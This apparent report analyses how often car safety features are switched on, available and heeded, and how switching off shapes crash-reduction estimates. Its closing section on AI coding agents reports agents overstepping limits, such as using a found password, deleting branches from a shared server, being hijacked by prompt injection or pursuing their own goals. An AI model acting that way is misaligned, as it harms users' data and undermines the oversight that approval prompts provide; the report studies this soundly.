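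European lawmakers could let the visual-only setting persist but still require the system to switch back on after a driver turns it off completely. Some drivers who now hear the warning would silence it permanently, and Cox and colleagues point out that drivers can easily miss a visual warning. Suppose half of drivers now keep the sound on and half switch off the whole system. If everyone moved to a lasting visual warning, speeding would fall further only if that warning were more than half as effective as the sound. The Commission's unpublished data could help replace the assumed half with a real figure.

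## Switched on, but not operating or not heeded

A safety feature that is switched on can still fail to protect a driver if it cannot work when needed or if the driver does not act on its warning. An on-rate does not measure either failure.

Availability, the share of its switched-on time in which a feature can operate, depends heavily on which driving is counted. A lane system may be available for most motorway driving but little town driving. The share of warnings that drivers heed also depends heavily on which warnings are counted, because drivers may ignore most alerts but respond to nearly all the important ones.

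### How often lane departure warning could operate

Flannagan and colleagues followed General Motors cars that recorded how long lane departure warning was ready to operate, and why it was not ready the rest of the time. In the median car, it was ready for about 80% of the time spent above 35 mph, the lowest speed at which it works, but in some cars the share was much lower.

The main obstacle was the lane markings. At speeds above 45 mph, the camera had no valid reading of the left line for 11.8% of driving time and of the right line for 12.6%. These figures overlap by an unknown amount, so the camera lacked a valid reading of at least one line for between 12.6% and 24.4% of the time. The car's software attributed only 0.07% to bad weather and 0.02% to low visibility, but it may have recorded rain that hid a line as an invalid line instead of bad weather.

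The 80% figure excludes driving below 35 mph. The cars averaged about 31 mph overall, so they must have spent much of their time below that speed. A car that spent half its driving time below 35 mph, averaging 15 mph, and half above it, averaging 47 mph, would match that average. If the warning were ready for 80% of the faster half, it would be ready for 40% of all driving time and 61% of all distance.

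In the median car, forward collision warning was ready for about 90% of the time that the car was traveling above 25 mph and the camera had detected a vehicle ahead. If the camera fails to detect a stopped car, that time is excluded from the calculation, so the failure doesn't lower the percentage. The counters for this feature also contained errors, which makes the 90% less reliable than the figure for lane departure warning.

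### When the car does not show that it has lost the lane

The General Motors figures rely on each car's own detection of the lane, which can only be checked with a second camera. *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) presents 389 hours of driving data from 62 car models, most of it recorded by three professional drivers in rental cars around Tampa, Florida. A device on the windscreen filmed the road, read the car's internal messages and ran openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that independently estimates where the lane lines are.

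The researchers call the feature they studied "lane keeping assist", but they describe lane centring. Their results are still relevant to lane-keeping assistance and lane departure warning, which also have to detect lane markings.

Wang, Wang and colleagues used these recordings in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) to study what makes the steering fail. They collected moments when the car was more than 25 cm from the centre of the lane or the system disengaged, and compared them with a similar amount of normal driving. They classed a deviation of more than 65 cm, or any disengagement, as a critical failure. On fairly straight roads with clear markings, cars stayed within about 20 cm of the centre. The failures most often involved faded markings, low contrast between the lines and the road surface, or sharp curves. On one pale road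 with white lines, a car strayed 40 cm to the right and then 80 cm to the left as a truck passed on the left.

Because the researchers selected the failures, the study shows what tends to cause them but not how often they happen. It does suggest where availability is likely to be low. The risk of deviation rose markedly on bends with a radius under about 170 metres, and the researchers note that rural roads often lack consistent markings.

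In *Silence Is Not Assurance* (October 2026), Yang, Ding and colleagues examined whether drivers can tell when the car has lost the lane. They studied the dashboard display that shows whether the car detects the lane markings, using 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of driving from 13 models made by Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda. They counted a second as "silent" if the display showed the lane as detected while openpilot's confidence in its own reading was below 50%.

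Openpilot can also be wrong, so the researchers combined three imperfect signals: the car's display, openpilot's confidence, and whether the driver steered hard within the next three seconds. They used a statistical model to estimate, from the pattern of agreement among the three, how often the markings were hard to see and how often each signal was right. The model assumes that the signals' errors are independent.

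The model estimated that the markings were hard to see in 13% of seconds. The display reported only an estimated 47% of those seconds (95% confidence interval 34% to 62%), while openpilot's confidence was low in 80% of them. In half of the periods when openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the display never reported a problem. Honda missed only 10% of such periods, but its result comes from a single model and 80 one-minute clips.

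The display also wrongly showed the lane as lost in 16% of the seconds when the markings were not hard to see. Together, these estimates imply that the display showed the lane as detected 80% of the time, but correctly for only about 73% of the total time. If a car cannot steer reliably when the markings are hard to see, availability calculated from its own status would be about seven percentage points too high. That estimate applies only to Yang and colleagues' sample, which came from driving selected for being difficult. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary trips.

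Silence does not always put the driver at risk. In 78% of silent seconds the driver was already in control of the steering, usually in a sharp turn. The other 22% amounted to 48 seconds per hour of driving. In the three seconds that followed, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more than when the display and openpilot agreed that the lane was visible. The car moved sideways by more than 50 cm in 46% of these cases, compared with 6% when the two agreed. The position measurements came from openpilot and are less precise when its confidence is low, so some of this movement may be measurement error. The difference was about as large on clear markings and in daylight, which suggests measurement error does not explain all of it.

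The study tested the detection display, not the alarm that sounds when a car leaves its lane, although the paper's subtitle refers to lane-keeping systems that do "not warn". A car that can't detect a line probably can't warn the driver about crossing it.

A car's model predicted what its display showed better than the driving conditions did. Hyundai's display showed a lost lane in 23% of seconds on faded markings and 14% on clear ones, while Toyota's showed one in 21% on faded markings and 31% on clear ones. Availability may therefore differ considerably between two cars with the same feature on the same road.

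### How drivers respond to collision alerts

Flannagan and colleagues also used the General Motors data to study what drivers did after an urgent collision alert. They looked at cases in which the driver's foot was on the accelerator when the alert came, and counted a non-response if the driver did not brake within three seconds. They inferred the situation from the camera's readings at the alert and four seconds later.

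| Situation | Share of alerts | Driver did not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slowing | 19% | 19% |
| Vehicle ahead stopped | 0.4% | 24% |
| Vehicle ahead at steady speed or accelerating | 31% | 54% |
| Oncoming vehicle, a false alert | 2% | 66% |
| Original vehicle no longer ahead | 47% | 81% |

Drivers appear not to have braked after about 60% of alerts, when the last column is weighted by the share of alerts. This figure is rough because the shares also include alerts that came when the driver's foot was off the accelerator. Drivers who did not brake may still have heeded the alert. In most cases the other vehicle soon moved out of the way or sped up, and a driver who considered the alert could reasonably do nothing or just ease off the accelerator. When the vehicle ahead was slowing, about four in five drivers braked.

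A driver who brakes after an alert may have been about to brake anyway, so braking doesn't prove that the driver heeded it. The General Motors cars allow a partial check, because they also logged when a collision alert would have been given if the driver hadn't switched the warning off. When the vehicle ahead was slowing or stopped, drivers with the warning off began braking 0.83 seconds after these silent alerts. Drivers who heard or felt an alert with the same timing began after 0.75 seconds, a difference of about eight feet of travel at 70 mph. Both groups braked about equally hard.

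Most of these drivers had probably already noticed the danger. The comparison is little help in judging the effect on the few who had not, because it leaves out anyone who took more than three seconds to brake. The drivers also chose their own settings, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Heeding would be better measured by subtracting the share of drivers who brake after a silent alert from the share who brake after a real one. If 81% braked after real alerts and 75% after silent ones, the alert would account for only six of the 81 percentage points. The study did not report how often drivers failed to respond with the warning off, so this difference is unknown.

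The study estimated how often the car went on to change lanes, but did not directly measure how drivers responded to lane departure warnings. At low mileage, about 20% of lane alerts came during lane changes without a turn signal. Such lane changes became more frequent as mileage grew, and made up a larger share of all lane alerts. They should have become rarer if the alerts had taught drivers to signal. The analysis pooled cars with the warning on and off, so it cannot show how drivers who received the alerts changed. The increase is at least consistent with drivers learning to ignore the alerts, a problem that could also affect the approval prompts of AI coding agents.

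### Drivers who cannot respond

Most lane alerts go to drivers who are awake and well, but many lane-drift crashes involve drivers who are asleep or unwell. Cicchino and Zuby (2017), in *Prevalence of driver physical factors leading to unintentional lane departure crashes*, examined 631 American lane-drift crashes from 2005 to 2007. Investigators had visited each scene and also used interviews and medical records. The driver was asleep or otherwise incapacitated in 34% of the crashes, and in 42% of those that caused serious or fatal injuries. Another 13% of drivers had a lesser medical problem, were over the legal alcohol limit, or had some other physical condition that might have kept them from regaining full control.

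A warning alone might have helped some of the third of drivers who were asleep or incapacitated, although these findings are often taken to mean that it could not. IIHS's *Drivers who drift from lane and crash often dozing or ill* (2016) splits this 34% into 17% asleep and 17% otherwise incapacitated. A warning almost certainly could not have helped drivers who had lost consciousness from a seizure, a stroke or drugs. But IIHS's *Waking up to the risks of drowsy driving* suggests that a lane departure warning can "jolt a driver awake", much like a rumble strip, so some of the sleeping drivers might have woken in time. The crash data cannot show how many. A warning could therefore have reached at most between 66% and 83% of the drivers in these crashes, depending on how many sleepers it would have woken.

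The true share of incapacitated drivers may be higher, because the crash survey covered only 6 a.m. to midnight and drivers often fall asleep at the wheel after midnight. The age of the data is partly an advantage, because few cars had lane departure warning in 2005. The sample should therefore resemble the drifts a warning has to deal with, not just those it failed to prevent.

Lane-keeping assistance that is switched on, available and working as designed may only delay an unconscious driver's crash, because the car may drift again after the system steers it back. Cicchino and Zuby conclude that such systems may also need to monitor the driver and bring the car safely off the road.

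### Super Cruise and the choice of denominator

A usage rate can depend heavily on the denominator, as it does for General Motors' Super Cruise. The system controls the car's speed and steering on mapped roads, mainly motorways, and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera checks that they are watching the road. Drivers choose when to engage it, unlike a safety feature that is on by default, so low use does not mean that they are rejecting a protection.

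LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues collected data from 2,642 Super Cruise-equipped Cadillac CT6 cars between February 2020 and April 2021 for *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*.

| Result | What was counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | Cars that engaged it at least once | Cars driven at least 100 miles and at least once on a motorway |
| 45% | Distance with it engaged | Distance on which the conditions for using it were met |
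| 18% | Distance with it engaged | All motorway distance |

How much owners use Super Cruise depends on how use is measured. Seventy-two percent of owners used it, but that includes anyone who tried it once for a minute. Drivers had it engaged for less than a fifth of their motorway miles, and only 14% of the cars that used it at all had it engaged for more than half of their motorway distance. The cars drove about 24 million miles in total, about 7% of them (1.7 million) with Super Cruise engaged.

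The 18% and the 45% differ because Super Cruise was not always available. If both figures cover the same motorway driving, the conditions for using it were met on about 40% of the distance (0.18 / 0.45). Those conditions included detected lane lines, a compatible road and the driver having enabled adaptive cruise control, so the 40% reflects drivers' choices as well as technical limits. Drivers who never enable adaptive cruise control are left out of the denominator of the 45%, so that figure overstates how popular Super Cruise is among people who could use it.

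The same study included automatic braking for pedestrians in 5,055 other General Motors vehicles. In 98.3% of them, the feature stayed at its factory setting, with both alerts and braking on, for the whole study. This feature has limits too, since it works only below 50 mph and less well at night.

Super Cruise also reminds drivers to pay attention, and drivers resolved 91% of these reminders before the system escalated. About half of engagements included at least one reminder. (The body of the paper gives 47%. The abstract gives 57%, which the body reports as the share of engagements in which the driver overrode the steering.) Drivers probably respond partly because ignoring the reminders has consequences. A driver who ignores them has to take over the steering, and one who still does not respond can be locked out of Super Cruise until the car is next restarted. An ordinary lane departure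 warning just stops if the driver ignores it. The 91% measures only how often drivers met the camera's criteria for attention, not whether they were thinking about the road.

### Multiplying the stages

For the General Motors cars with lane departure warning, there are figures for all three stages after fitting. The warning was on for about 50% of driving time and ready for about 80% of the time above 35 mph. If every driver who is neither asleep nor incapacitated heeds it, the share heeded in drifts that would lead to a crash is 66%, or 83% if every sleeping driver wakes as well. Multiplying gives

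0.50 × 0.80 × 0.66 = 0.26,

or 0.33 with the higher figure. So even if every driver who could respond did so, the warning would be heeded in only about 26% to 33% of dangerous drifts at these speeds. The deployment count for the same cars is 100%. Some of the drivers who responded would still crash because they reacted too late.

These shares are averages over driving time or over crashes in other cars, but an exact calculation would require shares measured on the same dangerous drifts. Multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer if the stages are linked to each other or to the risk of drifting.

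One such link appears in the General Motors data, where the warning was on for only about 43% of unsignalled lane crossings. If dangerous drifts follow the same pattern, the result falls to between 23% and 29%.

A link between lane markings and drifting could matter more. Suppose drivers spend 70% of their time on well-marked highways, where the warning is available 95% of the time, and 30% on rural roads, where it is available 45% of the time. Average availability is 80%, as in the study. But if 70% of their dangerous drifts happen on the rural roads, the warning is available during only 60% of those drifts (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.45).

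| Assumption | On | Available | Heeded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average figures | 50% | 80% | 66–83% | 26–33% |
| On-rate taken at lane crossings | 43% | 80% | 66–83% | 23–29% |
| Drifts also concentrated on rural roads (invented) | 43% | 60% | 66–83% | 17–21% |

Multiplying the averages can also give too low a figure, when the warning is switched on more in the cars where it is available more. In the Chevrolet Equinox, drivers who spent more of their time between 35 and 55 mph were more likely to switch the lane warning off, and across all the cars the camera lost the lane markings more often at lower speeds. The warning may therefore have been off most in the cars where it would have worked least. Suppose half of a group of cars have the warning on 90% of the time and available 95% of the time, and the other half have it on 60% and available 65%. The averages are 75% and 80%,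 which multiply to 60%, but the warning is both on and available 62% of the time. The error is small in this example, but it grows when the cars differ more from each other.

A car's own log cannot fully measure availability during dangerous drifts, because the car can record a line crossing only if its camera detects the line. The General Motors log therefore missed crossings on roads where the camera detected no markings, and the measurement needs those crossings.

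Crash records can fill part of this gap. *The influence of roadway characteristics on potential safety benefits*, a simulation study of lane departure warning and prevention, notes that markings are frequently missing on American roads. According to a summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation, the researchers simulated 478 real crashes in which a driver drifted off the road, without any lane system, with a warning, and with automatic steering. They then repeated the simulations with lane markings and a 3.6-metre shoulder added. The difference between the two sets of results shows how much missing markings and narrow shoulders together limit the systems in drifts that lead to crashes.

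## How switching off changes estimates of crashes prevented

Most estimates of how many crashes a lane system prevents come from comparing cars that have it with cars that do not. This comparison measures the effect across all equipped cars, including those whose drivers switched the system off. A regulator deciding whether to make the system compulsory needs this estimate, because some drivers will switch it off. But a driver deciding whether to put up with the beeping needs to know the effect among drivers who keep the system on.

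### From one effect to the other

Suppose that a group of cars would have 100 lane-drift crashes a year without a lane departure warning, 51 of them involving drivers who would leave the warning on if they had it. If the warning prevents 22% of those 51 crashes and does nothing when it is off, fitting it to every car prevents about 11 crashes. The effect among users is 22%, but the effect among the equipped is 11%. In general,

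E = q × U,

where E is the effect among the equipped, U is the effect among users, and q is the share of the crashes expected without the feature that would involve drivers who leave it on. If those drivers are in as much danger as everyone else, q equals the on-rate.

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients do not take their pills. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to a treatment with everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not they took the treatment. In 1984 the evaluation researcher Howard Bloom published a correction for people who do not take up what a trial offers, which divides the overall effect by the share who do.

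Bloom's correction relies on random assignment to make the two groups alike and assumes that the offer has no effect on people who turn it down. People who accept can differ from those who refuse, because the correction uses the difference in outcomes per person. Crash studies, however, report percentages. If drivers who leave the warning on rarely drift anyway, preventing a given number of their crashes is a larger percentage reduction, so q has to be a share of crashes rather than of cars.

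Scharber (2024) draws the same distinction in *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes*, a study for the American road safety regulator NHTSA. Existing estimates describe the effect of lane systems as drivers use them, and Scharber suggests dividing that effect by the use rate to find the effect when a system is on.

Even when the effect is estimated only among drivers who use the feature, the estimate includes crashes in which the feature could not have worked. Wiacek and colleagues describe a 2019 Honda Accord that left the road on a bend at 34 mph and hit a tree. Its lane system was on, but the road had no lane markings and the car was travelling below the speed the system needs, about 45 mph.

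### Cicchino's estimate for lane departure warning

Cicchino (2018), in *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates*, used crash reports from 25 American states for 2009 to 2015 to compare how often cars with and without the warning had relevant crashes (single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on). Cars with the warning had 11% fewer of these crashes, and 21% fewer with injuries, after allowing for differences between the drivers. The 21% reduction narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

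Nobody recorded whether the warnings were on. The closest available figure is from 2016, when IIHS observers at dealerships found them on in 51% of vehicles. That rate would imply that the warnings reduced all relevant crashes by about 22% among drivers who used them. The estimate changes considerably if the warnings were on during a smaller or larger share of dangerous driving.

| Share of expected crashes with the warning on | Effect among users, all relevant crashes | Effect among users, injury crashes |
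|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 64% |
| 51% | 22% | 41% |
| 70% | 16% | 30% |

The 51% also covers systems that steer, while Cicchino studied warnings. Scharber cites a rate of 45% for warning-only systems in the same observations. Using that rate would raise the 22% to 24%.

Dividing by about a half also doubles any error in the original estimate. If the 11% estimate was only just significant, its 95% confidence interval would run from just above zero to about 21%. The interval for users would then run from just above zero to about 41%, before allowing for uncertainty about the on-rate.

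IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017) describes the 11% and 21% reductions as modest compared with two earlier results. A study of American truck fleets found that the warning cut relevant crashes nearly in half, and a Swedish study of Volvos found a 53% reduction in relevant injury crashes. Cicchino estimated that the new results would have been similar if drivers had always kept the warning on.

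The arithmetic only partly supports that. An 11% effect would become about 50% only if the warning were on in just 22% of expected crashes. For a 21% effect to become 53%, it would have to be on in 40%, which is more believable. The earlier studies also did not record how often the warning was on, so their results are effects among equipped vehicles too and would need the same adjustment.

The formula can also show when an estimate is too large. A feature can prevent crashes only while it is on, so the effect among the equipped cannot exceed q, the share of dangerous driving done with the feature on. Cicchino found that cars with the warning had 86% fewer fatal crashes of the relevant types, but fatal crashes were too rare for the model that adjusted for differences between drivers. If the warning was on for about half of the dangerous driving, it could not have caused a reduction of more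 than about half. Most of the rest must come from chance or from differences between the cars' drivers.

### Whether careful drivers leave it on

Two kinds of self-selection can distort these results. The first is in who buys the feature. The warning was optional on the cars in Cicchino's study, and careful people may be more willing to pay for it. Adjusting for drivers' age, sex and insurance risk lowered the estimated reduction in all relevant crashes from 18% to 11%, so measured differences between buyers and non-buyers accounted for more than a third of the apparent benefit. If unmeasured differences accounted for another three percentage points, the true reduction would be 8% for drivers of equipped cars, and 16% instead of 22% for those who use the feature.

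Other equipment causes a similar problem. IIHS notes that carmakers often sold the warning in a package with front crash prevention. HLDI found no reduction in insurance claims for the few cars that had the warning without that package. But claims data do not show the type of crash, so a small reduction in lane-drift crashes could easily go unnoticed.

The second kind of self-selection is in who leaves the feature on. The 51% of cars with a lane system on would account for 33% of expected crashes if their drivers crashed slightly less than half as often as the other drivers, and for 70% if they crashed about 2.2 times as often. Both ratios are large for two groups of drivers who bought similar cars.

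The best evidence on the direction of the error comes from the General Motors log, where the warning was on for about 43% of unsignalled lane crossings, compared with 50% of driving time. If dangerous drifts follow the same pattern, an 11% reduction in crashes among drivers who have the warning implies a reduction of about 26% among those who use it. This suggests that careful drivers leave the warning on somewhat more, so dividing by the share of driving time understates the percentage reduction in users' crashes. But the warning may itself have made its users signal more, which could also explain the gap.

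In Wiacek and colleagues' sample of crashed Hondas, drivers with the lane system on were 42 years old on average and those with it off were 45. The researchers found no clear difference between men and women in how often the system was on. These similarities are weak evidence that the two groups are equally careful, because drivers of the same age can still differ greatly in how fast they drive or how often they look at a phone.

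### Whether the dealership rate holds before a crash

If the 49% found in crashed Hondas applies to Cicchino's cars, the effect among users is still about 22%. The 49% may be close to the dealership figure of 51% partly by luck, because the dealership figure covers nine makes and the Honda figure covers only one.

A crash recorder also misses the crashes that the feature prevented. If the warning is on in 51% of expected lane-drift crashes and prevents 22% of those, then of every 100 expected crashes, 40 still happen with it on and 49 with it off, so an investigator would find it on in 45% of the crashes. This affects the Honda figure much less, because that figure covers crashes of every type.

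The same gap could be used to measure the effect among users without comparing them with unequipped cars. Suppose recorders showed the warning on in 45% of lane-drift crashes but in 51% of crashes where another vehicle hit the car from behind. The ratio of "on" to "off" would be 0.82 in the first group and 1.04 in the second. The first ratio is about 21% lower, which is the effect among users, apart from rounding. Careful drivers could still distort the result if they drift less, but all the cars would have the same equipment.

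### Whether habits persist when the feature is off

A warning might teach drivers to signal and stay in their lane, and they could keep the habit after switching the warning off. IIHS's *Stay within the lines* (2017) describes a trial with 40 Michigan teenagers who drove Hondas fitted with several warnings. Twenty drove for three weeks with the warnings disabled, then eight weeks with them on, then three more weeks with them disabled. The other 20 drove similar cars for the same 14 weeks and never received a warning.

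Unsignalled lane departures fell by more than a third while the warnings were on. After researchers disabled them, the share of lane changes without a signal rose but remained about 75% lower than at the start, according to IIHS. These two figures are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things, so the size of the lasting benefit is unclear. Still, the share stayed below its starting level, which counts against the assumption that a warning has no effect when it is off.

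If drivers who switched the feature off still have some benefit, H, the formula becomes

E = q × U + (1 − q) × H.

With q at 51% and E at 11%, a lasting benefit of 5% reduces the effect among users from 22% to 17%. H can also be negative. In the same trial, the teenagers spent more time close behind other vehicles while the forward collision warning was on, and the researchers suspected that they were relying on it. The teenagers followed less closely once it was disabled, but a driver who kept relying on a warning after switching it off would be worse off than one who never had it. If H were −5%, the effect among users would be 26%.

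Three weeks is too short to show whether new habits last. In the General Motors cars, lane changes without a signal became more frequent as mileage grew, which suggests that adult owners learned little that would persist once the warning was off. Some owners also bought their car used with the warning already off, so they could not have learned from it. H is therefore probably small, and uncertainty about the on-rate matters more.

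### What a higher on-rate should do

When IIHS found lane systems switched on in 87% of cars in 2023, its president said the increased acceptance "should translate into larger reductions in crash rates". By the formula, a rise from 51% to 87% should multiply the effect among equipped cars by 1.7. Cicchino's 11% reduction in crashes would become 19%, and the 21% reduction in injury crashes would become 36%. But after adjusting for the mix of makes and the spread of lane-keeping assistance, the share switched on rose only from about 60% to 73%, which would raise the 11% to about 13%.

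The reduction across all cars on the road is much smaller, because many do not have the feature. HLDI estimated that 28% of registered American vehicles had lane departure warning in 2023. If those vehicles were driven like the rest, an 11% reduction in their relevant crashes would prevent about 3% of all relevant crashes, and a 19% reduction would prevent about 5%.

The largest studies that could test the prediction come from the PARTS partnership, and they also measure the effect among equipped cars. Aukema, Berman and colleagues reported the partnership's first results in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. The partnership's later injury study added cars up to model year 2023. Both studies compared cars that had one of three sets of lane features with cars that had none, and counted only crashes in which a single vehicle left the road.

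| Cars and crashes | Warning only | Warning and lane-keeping | Lane centring as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model years 2015–20, all crashes (Aukema and colleagues) | 3%, not significant | 8% | 9% |
| Model years 2015–23, all crashes (PARTS) | 2%, not significant | 5% | 4% |
| Model years 2015–23, moderate or worse injuries (PARTS) | 5%, not significant | 9% | 11% |

None of the estimates for all crashes is near 19%. They fell when PARTS added newer cars, but this may be due to chance, as the confidence intervals overlap, or to a change of method. PARTS also compared cars from model years 2015 to 2019 with those from 2020 to 2023 and found no significant change in the effect of any set of lane features.

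This is not good evidence that higher use failed to prevent crashes. If lane-keeping assistance cut users' crashes by 9%, raising the on-rate from 60% to 73% would increase the reduction across all equipped vehicles from 5.4% to 6.6%. PARTS's estimate for all model years has a confidence interval of 3.1% to 7.4%, and splitting the sample widens the intervals, so a rise of about one percentage point would almost certainly go undetected.

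The low level of the estimates is more informative. Cicchino's 11% estimate for warnings is well above 4.7%, the upper limit of PARTS's estimate for all crashes. Differences in crash type may explain part of the gap. PARTS left out sideswipe and head-on crashes because police reports do not show which vehicle left its lane first. For single-vehicle crashes, PARTS's estimate deserves more weight because its sample is so large. With an on-rate of 45%, its 2% estimate implies that the warning prevents only about 4% of users' crashes.

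Switching off also explains little of the difference in effectiveness between lane systems and emergency braking. Aukema and colleagues suggest that lane systems may look less effective because drivers turn them off half the time. Correcting for that would double the estimated crash reduction for lane systems, from 8% to 16%, which is still far below the 49% reduction in front-to-rear crashes from emergency braking. Emergency braking has an on-rate of 93%, so the same correction would raise its estimate only to 53%.

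### Estimates from General Motors and for fatal crashes

The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) has repeatedly estimated the effect of lane-keeping assistance in General Motors cars. Wiacek and colleagues cite a 17% reduction in crashes where the car left the road from one of its earlier studies, and Scharber cites 15% for model years 2017 to 2021. For the latest study, UMTRI (2026) matched equipment records for about 12 million cars from model years 2020 to 2024 to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. GM (2026) puts the reduction at 15%, and CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) gives 14% for injury crashes.

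These estimates have not risen either, but it is unclear whether they should have, because IIHS observed no General Motors cars in 2023. Scharber notes that lane-keeping was on in 72% of the Chevrolets IIHS observed in 2016. Even if every owner now left it on, the effect would be only 1.4 times as large as in 2016.

Differences in how many drivers keep the feature on cannot alone explain why UMTRI's estimates are about three times as high as PARTS's. If they did, and 72% of General Motors drivers had the feature on, about 24% of drivers in PARTS's cars would have had it on. The studies also define crashes differently, and the systems may differ in how well they steer.

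Fatal crashes are too rare for precise estimates. Scharber compared crashes in which a car left the road with crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind. Lane-keeping should not affect the second type, so the method, called quasi-induced exposure, uses it as a measure of how much the cars were driven. Cars with lane-keeping were in 519 fatal crashes of the first type and 318 of the second, a ratio of 1.63. Cars without it were in 1,775 and 897, a ratio of 1.98. The ratio was 18% lower for cars with lane-keeping, or 24% lower after adjusting for speed limits, alcohol, driver age and other factors.

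The 95% confidence interval for the 24% estimate runs from 2% to 42%. The study included only models on which lane-keeping was either standard or unavailable, which is a strength because careful buyers could not choose it as an option. At the 55% on-rate that Scharber cites for such systems in 2016, the effect among users would be about 44%. The 24% estimate compares equipped cars with unequipped ones, so a footnote suggesting that it measures the benefit of switching on a disabled system contradicts the study's main text.

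### Why steering spoils a clean test

To test the formula, researchers would need a feature whose on-rate changed while its effect among users stayed the same. Drivers left lane systems on more over time, but by 2023 almost all of the systems could also steer the car. A larger effect in newer cars could therefore mean that more drivers left the system on, that it worked better, or both.

The 87% also combines two kinds of use. Steering was on in 76% of the cars with lane-keeping assistance, and another 11% had only the warning on. A better prediction multiplies each share by its own effect. PARTS's results, together with the 2016 on-rates of 45% for warnings and 55% for steering, imply effects among users of about 4% and 10%. The predicted effect among cars with lane-keeping assistance is then

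0.76 × 10% + 0.11 × 4% = 8%.

That is only three points above PARTS's 5%, and it borrows on-rates from one region and a different mix of makes.

Lane centring makes the comparison even harder. A car can have lane-keeping on all the time and lane centring on for only a few miles. Aukema and colleagues warn that differences between cars with and without lane centring reflect how drivers use both systems as well as how each system works.

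Cars without any lane system are also becoming rare. Scharber reports that the share of new American cars with lane-keeping assistance rose from 9% in model year 2016 to 79% in 2023. PARTS had too few unequipped cars from 2020 onwards for a reliable comparison, so it measured how crash rates changed in unequipped cars from 2015 to 2019, assumed that the trend continued, and subtracted it. If the trend flattened after 2019, this would subtract too much and understate the benefit of newer systems.

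A feature's effect can grow without much change in use, as happened with emergency braking. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that it reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. IIHS found front crash prevention turned on in 93% of the cars it observed in 2016 and 96% in 2023. That increase in use would raise a 46% effect only to about 47%, so better technology probably accounts for most of the rest of the improvement.

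Differences between groups of drivers are equally hard to interpret without data on whether the systems were switched on. PARTS found that lane systems were notably less effective in cars originally sold to fleets. Fleet drivers may switch them off more, or they may drive differently. MITRE found in August 2026 that cars with lane systems made up a higher share of road-departure crashes when the driver was older. Low use is unlikely to explain this, because older drivers in the General Motors log were less likely to switch the warning off.

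### Forecasts of crashes and deaths prevented

Whether a forecast accounts for switching off depends on the source of its effect estimate. IIHS calculated from Cicchino's results that lane departure warning would have prevented nearly 85,000 police-reported crashes and more than 55,000 injuries in 2015 if every American passenger vehicle had had it. Cicchino's estimated reductions of 11% and 21% already include drivers who switched the warning off, so multiplying the 85,000 by an on-rate of 51% would count switching off twice.

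The forecast assumes that everyone would use the warning as much as the people who chose to buy it. If making the warning standard reduced the on-rate from 51% to 40%, the number of crashes prevented would fall to about 67,000. If every driver kept the warning on, the number would be about 167,000.

A similar calculation is possible for fatal crashes. Scharber counted 5,178 fatal crashes in 2022 in which a single vehicle left a road with a speed limit of at least 40 mph. If none of those cars had lane-keeping, fitting it to all of them would have prevented 24%, or about 1,240 crashes. The confidence interval is about 100 to 2,200 crashes. Some of the cars already had lane-keeping, so fitting it to the rest would have prevented fewer.

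Other figures describe what a feature could do without accounting for how drivers use it. IIHS says that lane systems "could address" up to 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles. This is the share of crashes that are of the relevant types, not a forecast of how many the systems would prevent. If the systems prevented 24% of those crashes, fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles would fall by between 5% and 6%.

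Cox and colleagues cite an estimate that widespread adoption of audible speed warnings would reduce fatal crashes by about 5%. If that estimate assumes drivers keep the sound on, the 14% on-rate in their study would reduce the benefit to about 0.7%.

In the best-known European forecast, the European Commission predicted that the 2019 safety rules would save more than 25,000 lives by 2038. The headline figure covers many features and comes without an on-rate, so readers can't tell from it how much switching off the Commission allowed for. A single correction would not work anyway, because drivers can switch off only some of the features.

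Allowing for drivers who switch a feature off matters most for speed assistance. Day and colleagues cite an estimate that a forecast would overstate the reduction in serious injuries by a factor of 2.4 if it assumed every car used speed-limiting assistance when drivers in fact chose when to use it.

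## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

Users of AI coding agents can also switch off a protection or stop paying attention to it. These agents are language models with tools for editing files, running commands on the user's computer and fetching web pages. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller. Approval prompts were the default in Claude Code, a popular agent, until August 2026. Its maker, Anthropic, has published unusually detailed figures on how users respond to the prompts.

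### What the prompts are for

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may go further than the user wanted, for example by using a password it found. It may misjudge the consequences and treat a shared database as a test copy. Text hidden in a web page or file may hijack it, an attack known as prompt injection. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it was not seeing this in practice at the time. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server.

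Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving a trace in the code. Checking the finished code may therefore not reveal these actions.

Users can lose the protection of approval prompts by turning them off for a whole session, by granting standing permissions that let the agent take certain actions without asking, or by approving prompts out of habit. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same behaviour among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

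A standing permission can be harmless if it covers only one routine command, such as running a project's tests. But permission to run any Python program lets the agent do almost anything without asking, because a program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Prompts then rarely appear, even though they are still switched on. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user's choice not to be asked again about a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) stays in effect for that command in that project after the session ends, while the same choice for file edits expires with the session.

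### What Claude Code users did with prompts

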